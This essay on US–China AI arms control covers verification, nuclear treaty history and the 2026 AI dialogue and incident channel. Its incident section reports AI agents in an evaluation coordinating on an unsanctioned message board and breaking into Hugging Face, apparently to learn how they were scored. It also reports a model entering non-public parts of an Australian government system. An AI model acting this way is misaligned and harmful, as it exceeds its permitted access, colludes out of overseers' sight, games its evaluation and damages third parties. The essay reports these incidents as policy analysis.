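Some critics think that even trying would be harmful. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July, argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese ones did not. China is also behind, so slowing everyone down would help it. Inspectors couldn't catch the cheating, because a model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory". The authors conclude that America should go as fast as it can and deny China the chips. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the essay that contains the verification argument.)

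Dodge and Hochberg base their claim that China would cheat mainly on its record in trade. Some evidence is closer to AI. The CyberWire reports that restricted Nvidia chips, which a US official thinks are in Inner Mongolia, may have trained a Chinese model. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, concludes that Chinese companies can't be expected to keep to American conditions. But Washington imposed these rules on China, and breaking them is different from breaking a promise that Beijing made. The case also suggests that American intelligence can sometimes find hidden chips. Governments need verification when they expect cheating, so the expectation that China would cheat rules out an agreement only if verification is also impossible.

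China's position on nuclear weapons fits badly with the claim that it wants limits on AI because it is behind. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, yet Vaynman and Volpe describe it as unwilling to consider nuclear arms control until it catches up. If Beijing saw treaties as a way to constrain stronger rivals, it should have been eager for nuclear arms control. A limit on AI training would still bind the leader first, and Americans would be right to ask what they got in return.

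The essay is right that inspectors can't tell what a model is for by looking at the hardware, but they can count chips today. It therefore goes too far in claiming that nobody can verify an agreement and that chip-hours are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". The essay's own policy of strict controls on every advanced chip, including those already sold, can't be enforced without knowing where the chips are. The essay cites smuggling as proof that an agreement would fail, but smuggling is at least as big a problem for export controls, which the receiving country does not help enforce.

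A large project would still be difficult with only a few hidden chips. Using the figures above, 10,000 hidden chips would need about 290 days for a run of 10^26 operations, which gives spies and whistleblowers some time to expose it. Better algorithms shorten that time every year, so pessimism about verification becomes more persuasive as the agreement gets older.

Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's violations of later treaties as historical evidence against an AI agreement. But they also write that Germany's violations were known at the time and that nobody was willing to act, so better inspection wouldn't have solved the problem. The record on detecting Soviet violations is mixed. American satellites spotted an illegal radar station near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it.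 The Soviet biological weapons programme, however, stayed largely hidden for nearly two decades. The obvious difference is that a radar station is enormous, while a fermenter used for weapons looks like any other fermenter. An AI agreement would be safer if it limited things that are as hard to hide as the radar station.

Treaty opponents' strongest argument is that if the United States lost its lead because of a treaty and China cheated undetected for even a year, Washington couldn't easily win the lead back. That is a good reason to refuse a limit that inspectors can't check, but not a reason to refuse modest limits that they can check.

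### Knowing when a rival is close

Inspectors who did their job perfectly would know how many chips China had and roughly what it was using them for, but they still might not know whether a Chinese model was about to become dangerous.

Analysts can work out how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and they have warning when that time shrinks. No number of chip-hours marks the point at which an AI model can design a pathogen or take over its own development. Its developers may not know until they test it, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as still in its early stages. They suggest running tests inside a protected part of a chip, so that one country could examine another's model without seeing its weights, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state.

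Dodge and Hochberg recount that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Nobody could have predicted this from the size of Anthropic's data centres. Vaynman and Volpe expect such breakthroughs to stay fairly public because companies want to advertise them. That was true of Mythos, but a company that expected to profit more from using a model than from selling it would have less reason to announce a breakthrough, and a military laboratory would have no reason to announce one.

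False alarms are just as likely. An intelligence agency that sees a rival fill a new building with chips can't tell whether they are producing a breakthrough or running an existing chatbot for many users. Under similar uncertainty in the late 1950s, US intelligence overestimated the Soviet missile force, which fed fears of a "missile gap". Counting chips would at least put an upper limit on the rival's computing power, as satellite photographs did for Soviet missiles in 1961. To learn what the rival's best model can do, a government would still need to test it or hear from someone who had.

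## How long nuclear agreements took, and why

Even if two governments can verify compliance with a limit, they still have to agree on one. Pessimists expect this to take years, and the nuclear record mostly supports them. The table gives separate dates for the first official proposal of each measure and the start of formal talks on it.

| Measure | First official proposal | Talks began | Signed | In force | Months of talks |
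|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | December 1945 | June 1946 | Never | Never | 6 |
| Hotline | April 1962 | December 1962 | June 1963 | June 1963 | 6 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Mid-1950s | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 57 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 34 |
| SALT I accords | January 1964 | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 30 |

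Negotiating an agreement often took less time than getting talks started. The two superpowers negotiated SALT I, the first limits on their long-range missiles, in 30 months, but Washington had proposed such limits almost six years before the talks began. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, a ban on spreading nuclear weapons to more countries, took nearly seven years to reach formal negotiation and less than three to negotiate.

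### The Baruch Plan

In August 1944, almost a year before the first atomic test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start talks on controlling it. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill decided to keep the bomb secret. The US government had no detailed plan for controlling it until March 1946, when a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Robert Oppenheimer was its main scientific author.

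Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how the scheme would have worked. A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. Countries could still have power stations that used fuel from the authority. The authority would spread its plants evenly among countries, so that no country would gain much by seizing the plants on its territory if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

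Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch changed the terms before he announced them in June:

- Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to prevent it.
- The Soviet Union would have to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, before the United States gave up anything comparable.
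- The United States would begin to destroy its bombs only once the system was running.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which every country would first destroy its atomic bombs, within three months. Permanent members would keep their vetoes. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

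Some historians think Stalin would have refused any plan. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that he was too close to success to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty, but this overstates his progress, since his first reactor for making plutonium was still two years from starting. Gromyko gave better evidence forty years later, when he said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Soviet archives contain cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which publishes them, warns that this doesn't mean he wanted an agreement. He also needed a reasonable-sounding alternative to Baruch's plan to stop Washington from profiting politically from its monopoly.

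Others blame the American terms. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, argued at the time that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said Baruch was asking it to give up both at once, after which Washington would decide whether to continue negotiating. According to Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Oppenheimer thought the plan had been "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

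These explanations are compatible, and Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The evidence about Stalin is somewhat stronger, because he committed himself to a bomb before he had seen any plan. However, Washington never formally offered him the milder version, so nobody can know how he would have answered. Truman probably wouldn't have carried out that version anyway. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years and were in no hurry to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think only radically different circumstances could have produced a deal, such as two powers of equal strength or Stalin's death in 1945.

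The United States proposed the detailed Baruch Plan ten months after Hiroshima and three years before the first Soviet test, so slow diplomacy did not cause its failure. The failure is much better evidence that rivals will not agree at all than that they will agree too late.

### Five years on a test ban

In February 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. Protests against testing spread around the world, and Moscow began to call for a ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes an American government that could not decide whether to support one. Eisenhower was interested, and complained that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The Pentagon and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis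 Strauss, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union broke the stalemate in March 1958 by announcing that it would unilaterally stop testing. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect a forbidden test. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could pick up atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. Formal talks began on 31 October.

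The negotiators then spent most of the next five years on inspection. New American data suggested that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The data turned out to be wrong, but opponents of a ban now had a new argument. In the early 1960s the Americans usually asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, later came down to 8 to 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet Union offered about three, withdrew the offer, and by the end of 1962 was hinting at two or three again. At their closest, the two sides were only a few visits a year apart. In his memoirs, Khrushchev explained that he was reluctant because inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

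The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union might have agreed on a nuclear test ban before 1963. By spring 1960 only two large questions remained, the number of inspections and the length of a pause in small underground tests, and the leaders expected to discuss both at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory, and the chance of an early agreement was lost.

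In the end the two sides left underground tests out of the ban. The United States had suggested such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it each time. By June 1963 he had been through the Cuban missile crisis, exchanged secret letters with Kennedy, and heard a speech in which Kennedy called for better relations. He was also quarrelling with China. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate Beijing, which was building a bomb and would refuse to sign. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, but only after Kennedy had met the Joint Chiefs of Staff's conditions on continued testing and better monitoring. Both superpowers then routinely tested underground, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for them to develop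 new weapons.

### Waiting for the other side to catch up

Ireland proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958. Such a ban was in both superpowers' interest. Each would have liked to be the only nuclear power, the political scientist Graham Allison writes in *The National Insecurity of AI*, but failing that, each preferred two nuclear powers to many. The proposal still took almost ten years to become a treaty. Several of America's NATO allies had reservations, and according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, the Irish foreign minister, Frank Aiken, had to wait for Kennedy to replace Eisenhower before the US government would overrule them.

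A US plan for a joint NATO nuclear fleet, with West German sailors aboard, caused a longer delay. The Soviet Union would not sign a ban on spreading nuclear weapons that made an exception for West Germany, the country it feared most. The Americans had dropped the plan by the end of 1966, and on 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty, with the article on inspections left blank. They added that article in January 1968 and signed the treaty on 1 July. It took effect only in March 1970, because the three sponsors and forty other countries had to ratify it first.

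SALT I shows more clearly what a government gains by waiting. In January 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their long-range missiles, when it had several times as many as the Soviet Union. Moscow wasn't interested. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, says that the Soviet Union equivocated until May 1968, by which time the balance of numbers had moved in its favour. President Lyndon Johnson announced on 1 July that talks would begin, but Washington postponed them after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August. On the day Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, Moscow said it was ready for talks. Nixon's staff then studied the question until November.

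Once talks began, the two sides disagreed about which weapons to count. The Soviet Union wanted to include American bombers in Europe that could reach its territory, but not its own missiles aimed at Western Europe. It also wanted to limit only missile defences and leave the missiles themselves for later. Nixon and the Soviet leadership broke the deadlock through direct exchanges in May 1971, and signed two agreements a year later. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors, later cut to 100. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

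Neither side stopped building during the negotiations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* reports that Soviet ICBMs rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500 in that period, while the American number stayed at 1,054. Even in the 1970s, an arms control treaty could miss the most important new technology. The Americans were fitting several warheads to each missile, and the agreement's freeze on launchers did not stop this, so the number of warheads kept growing.

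### Where the time went

Each of these delays had its own main cause, though some of them overlapped:

| Cause of delay | Example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for parity | Soviet reluctance to discuss missile limits, 1964–68 | 52 months |
| Inspection | Test-ban talks, 1958–63 | Most of 57 months |
| Ratification | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968–70 | 20 months |
| Forming a position at home | Nixon's review before SALT, 1969 | 10 months |
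| Distrust after another crisis | Czechoslovakia, until Nixon took office | 5 months |

These figures make ratification look slower than it usually was. The test ban came into force 66 days after it was signed, and Congress approved both SALT I agreements within about four months of signing. The figures also understate the delay caused by distrust, because the U-2 affair ended the test-ban talks' best chance of an early settlement. Domestic arguments continued during every negotiation, and nobody can measure how much time they added.

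Governments can shorten some of these delays. They can review their own policy before anyone offers talks, and they can avoid a dispute over inspection by limiting something they can monitor by satellite. Negotiators cannot make the two sides reach parity sooner. Hatz describes a similar argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

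Nuclear agreements didn't always require parity, which matters for AI because the American lead grew in 2026. The United States was far ahead in warheads when the two sides signed the hotline agreement and the test ban in 1963. Neither agreement fixed the size of either arsenal, so the weaker side could sign without accepting permanent inferiority. The Soviet Union resisted proposals that would have frozen its disadvantage, in 1946 and again in 1964. Beijing has the same reason to refuse a cap that would hold Chinese companies at their present share of the world's computing power, but that reason doesn't apply to a rule against a particular dangerous use.

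### How much AI changes during a negotiation

METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) over *m* months. Washington and Beijing spent at least a year on their 2024 statement about nuclear weapons and AI. At METR's estimated rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of 10 in 12 months (3.3 doublings) and about 320 in the 30 months SALT I took (8.3 doublings). The last column uses the slower trend of 2019–2025.

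| Negotiation | Months | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test-ban talks | 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| Hotline | 6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 2024 US–China statement | 12 or more | 10 or more | 3.3 or more |
| SALT I | 30 | 320 | 20 |
| All test-ban talks | 57 | 58,000 | 280 |

The longest time horizon today, 27 hours, is about three and a half working days. After a year at the faster rate it would be nearly seven working weeks, and after 30 months more than four working years. Negotiators who began by defining a dangerous model as one that could do a week's work would finish with a definition that covered every cheap model on the market and did not distinguish the most dangerous ones. They could revise the terms during the talks, as the test-ban negotiators did with the number of inspections, but each revision reopens the negotiation.

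The bottom row shows the limits of the method. A factor of 58,000 would give AI a time horizon of almost 800 working years, and nobody could write a test for that. Trends of this kind don't continue indefinitely, and even over 30 months the estimate depends heavily on the doubling time, as the last column shows.

The calculation matters only for agreements whose terms depend on how capable AI is. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the 2024 statement in which the two countries affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement would mean the same if AI were 320 times as capable, and so would a hotline agreement. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, through several generations of radar and computers, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Speed can still hurt talks on a lasting rule by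 changing what each side hopes to gain. A government that expects its position to be much better in six months has a reason to wait, as Moscow did in 1964.

### When diplomacy was quick

Three episodes went much faster than average. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. Eight months later the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow.

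Both governments had proposed such a link before the crisis. The United States suggested "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, and the Soviet Union proposed something similar in July, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. But both proposals were small parts of plans for general disarmament, which had no chance. On 12 December, the United States usefully suggested in a working paper that the two sides could adopt such measures "either as a group or separately". After that, they only had to settle practical matters such as routes, equipment and costs. The hotline didn't limit any weapons, so it needed no inspectors. It also needed no Senate vote, and the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) came into force the day it was signed. The two governments used the line during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

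The final test-ban talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and produced an agreed text on 25 July. ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, attributes this speed to almost a decade of earlier deliberation. That deliberation did help, but most of it concerned a different treaty that would have banned all tests. The 1963 text, which excluded underground tests, was ready because Washington had offered it several times before. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* points out that this exclusion also removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil. The negotiators could therefore avoid the issue that had blocked agreement since 1958.

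The fastest episode involved no negotiations. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried and failed to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and American officials began to worry about who controlled the thousands of Soviet nuclear artillery shells. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, suggested withdrawing some American weapons from ships. President George H. W. Bush asked for something broader, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, and the Pentagon worked it out in three weeks. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would scrap all its ground-based short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships, and challenged Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev replied with matching cuts eight days later, on 5 October. Susan Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile fell by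 half between 1990 and 1994, its largest cut ever over so short a period.

Here too the ideas were old. Gorbachev had urged many of the same measures for years, according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research institute in Washington. Bush also gave up little that he still wanted. Cheney said the short-range weapons no longer had military value because the Soviet invasion of Western Europe they were meant to deter was no longer likely. Each president was also cutting weapons that his own armed forces held. An American president could not scrap a company's AI models with a speech, although the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models came close.

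Governments agreed on some measures quickly by leaving out the parts that take long to negotiate, which made the agreements weaker. The hotline set no limits. The test ban allowed underground testing, and the 1991 cuts came without inspections or any legal obligation. American officials have since accused Russia of not keeping all its promises about short-range weapons, and they have no agreed way to check. A government in a hurry can therefore get an agreement within months, but probably not one that puts verified limits on what its rival may build.

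Some of the work that speeds up an agreement can be done before negotiations begin. Scientists can study how to detect violations, as they did for nuclear tests in 1958. Officials can write a draft, win over their own armed forces, and separate the modest proposals from the ambitious ones. This preparation is not enough by itself. The limited test ban was on offer for four years before Khrushchev accepted it, and the Cuban missile crisis did much to change his mind. That crisis could easily have led to war, and Kennedy put the chance at between one in three and even.

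Governments can also make little use of a crisis if they have no agreement ready to sign. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States already had proposals for a hotline and a limited test ban. The test ban proposal was still usable after four years because its terms didn't depend on the design of the bomb. At the current rate measured by METR, AI time horizons would double thirteen times in four years, so drafters of an AI agreement for a future crisis would do well to leave out capability thresholds.

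## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of AI incidents. According to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, they had also agreed that a human should be involved in any major military action. They had set no limit on what either country may build, train or release.

Diplomacy can produce arms control, confidence-building measures such as hotlines, and statements of principle. A statement of principle records a shared view of how governments should behave, but creates no means of enforcing it.

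| Date | Step | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Confidence-building measure | One meeting, with no follow-up under Biden |
| November 2024 | Humans to control the use of nuclear weapons | Statement of principle | In both governments' texts |
| May 2026 | Agreement in Beijing to hold a dialogue | Promise of a confidence-building measure | First session held in September |
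| September 2026 | Dialogue on risks and benefits | Confidence-building measure | No later session announced |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Promise of a confidence-building measure | No published rules or staff |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | Statement of principle | American account only |

Nothing in the table is arms control.

### The first talks, 2023–2024

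Both countries signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi agreed at a summit near San Francisco to hold government talks on AI. The delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a matter of national security and technology governance. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides published no joint statement. More than two years passed before the next official talks, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls remarkable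 given the pace of AI development.

Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons at a summit in Lima in November 2024. The United States had already made such control its policy in 2022, so it gave up nothing by agreeing, but it had spent at least a year persuading Beijing to do the same. The commitment is both unverifiable and narrow. As Lonergan points out, AI can create new risks even if neither country lets a machine launch a weapon, because armed forces also use it to collect intelligence, recommend targets and support decisions. A president could have ten minutes to react to a warning, rely only on an AI system's summary, and still comply with the statement.

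The two governments moved further apart on AI in 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, the United States refused to sign a declaration on AI that China signed. In July the White House promised in its AI Action Plan to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later China proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

Unofficial talks continued, however. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of dialogues in which American and Chinese experts from think tanks and universities discuss shared dangers. At one such meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and the West agreed on a list of "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Neither government has adopted the list.

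### From Beijing to the September agreement

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and finds "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington advertised deals, and Beijing a doctrine of how the two powers should get along.

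Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks and to focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Quartz (2026). In July, Beijing was still deciding which ministries to send, and it wanted technical rather than political talks. The two sides met in New York on the weekend of 19 September, about eighteen weeks after the summit, and discussed both AI and tariffs. China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

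At that meeting Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent told reporters he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal. Trump and Xi accepted the idea within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. By comparison, the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow took six months, though that included installing the equipment.

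Each government published its own version of the result. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both:

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
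|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

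The wording is so close that the officials probably worked from one draft. The White House also reported that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Beijing kept writing "AI". The difference matters little as long as both governments mean AI in general. If "super intelligence" meant only systems far more capable than humans, the governments would have no such systems to discuss through the channel yet.

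The larger differences are in what each government added. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the leaders' conversation, Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The American passage on the dialogue includes only a promise to exchange views and open a channel. The Chinese text also records that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which both governments confirmed, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum would probably do more than the AI channel to stop a collision between warships from becoming a battle, because it involves the officers who command the ships.

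### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent described what they had agreed about military AI in three ways, all quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
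- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision an AI system makes, and the other two cover only "major" ones. A drone that chose its own target would violate the first but perhaps not the others. The Pentagon probably prefers the narrower reading, since in February it pressed Anthropic to drop its restriction on lethal autonomous warfare. "Involved" is also vague, because it would include an officer who approved a thousand AI-selected targets with one click.

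The Chinese account of the meeting, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention military AI. In it, Xi calls for more "communication and coordination" to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and Trump calls for cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. Beijing may still accept what Bessent described, since its own phrase about human control is broader and it endorsed a similar rule for nuclear weapons in 2024. But both governments put the nuclear rule in writing, and a government is harder to hold to a promise that only the other side has reported. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

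### Whether the dialogue met, and who would run it

Both governments had promised another exchange around November. By 17 November they had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and there was no public sign of a separate session by early December. China announced that the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi had created at their earlier summits, held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), so it would probably have announced a formal AI session too.

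The governments may count Trump and Xi's conversation as the promised exchange. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. That comparison would take engineers several days, and Trump and Xi had an hour to discuss every topic.

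Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they may settle a $30 billion package of tariff cuts there and decide the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami. The G20 as a whole is unlikely to reach one, because the United States, which is hosting the summit, has asked the group not to govern AI.

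It is also unclear who would answer the incident channel. American security officials and diplomats led the AI talks in 2024, but a Treasury secretary and a vice premier for the economy led them in 2026. The two men know each other well and can reach their presidents quickly. But neither commands an army or tests AI models, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt their contact on AI.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names at least nine American bodies that help govern frontier AI, including the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the State Department. None is clearly responsible for model testing, release decisions or talks with China about risk. In China, responsibility is similarly spread across the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army. A working channel between the two countries needs staff on duty day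 and night who know which officials to alert. Washington and Moscow set up staffed centres for this purpose in 1987, 24 years after their hotline.

### What counts as an incident

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". He says it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House text doesn't define such incidents. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

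The agreement on nuclear accidents that Washington and Moscow signed in September 1971 is a closer precedent than the hotline. Each government promised to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to render it harmless. The agreement limited no weapons, but it gave officers instructions on when to call and what to do next, which the AI channel does not yet have.

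### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, two months before the agreement, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging inadequate safeguards.

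Washington arguably had reason to warn Beijing, even though the victim was a private company and no government had ordered the attack. Chinese developers publish many of their open-weight models on Hugging Face, and Beijing could have suspected sabotage if it had learned that hundreds of agents from an American military contractor were inside the site. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned that major powers distrust each other so deeply that one could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

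A less prominent incident came even closer to the kind the channel is meant for. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but a Chinese health ministry would have had more.

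OpenAI's staff were best placed to know what had happened at Hugging Face because they had the agents' records. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but not necessarily who or why. The federal government depended on one of the two companies to tell it. Compliance with Trump's June executive order was voluntary, and the order dealt with models awaiting release, not accidents during internal tests. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but to a state office, and most of its definitions of such an incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. No AI law entitled federal officials to hear about the break-in the same day, so how soon they could have used a channel to Beijing depended largely on OpenAI.

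To reassure China, a message would have needed to cover at least four things:

1. which systems the agents had entered, and when
2. whether they were still running
3. why Beijing should believe that no American official had ordered the attack
4. what traces Chinese companies should look for in their own networks

All of this information would have come from the companies, and some of it was sensitive. Telling China how to recognise the agents would also have revealed their capabilities. The third item is the hardest, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident.

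Suppose China suffers 200 intrusions by American AI agents, of which 100 are accidental and 100 are deliberate. Washington reports 90 of the accidents and falsely reports 30 of the deliberate intrusions as accidents. Only 90 of the 120 reported accidents are real, so Beijing should be 75 percent confident in such a report. Now suppose that American companies tell the government about only half of the accidents in time, so it can report just 45 of them.

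| | Chance of an accident if Washington calls | Chance of an accident if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Companies always tell the government in time | 75% | 12.5% |
| Companies do so half the time | 60% | 44% |

Without any channel, Beijing would put the chance at 50 percent. A call from Washington barely changes that estimate if companies are slow to report. Prompt reporting makes the channel much more useful, but it also makes silence much more suspicious. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the usefulness of an incident channel between governments is limited by the quality of reporting inside each country.

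### Leaders who don't command the systems

Kennedy and Khrushchev each commanded the weapons they were discussing, so either could make a promise over the hotline and then order it carried out. During the Hugging Face break-in, Trump could have passed on what OpenAI told him and asked the company to stop. The June letter to Anthropic shows that the government can do more than ask, but limiting foreigners' access to finished models might not have stopped agents in an American company's own test.

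Xi can give orders to Chinese companies more easily, but a company might not be able to stop an attack. If criminals in another country download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to attack an American hospital, neither Beijing nor the developer can switch the model off. China could still tell Washington what it knew about the model and deny any part in the attack.

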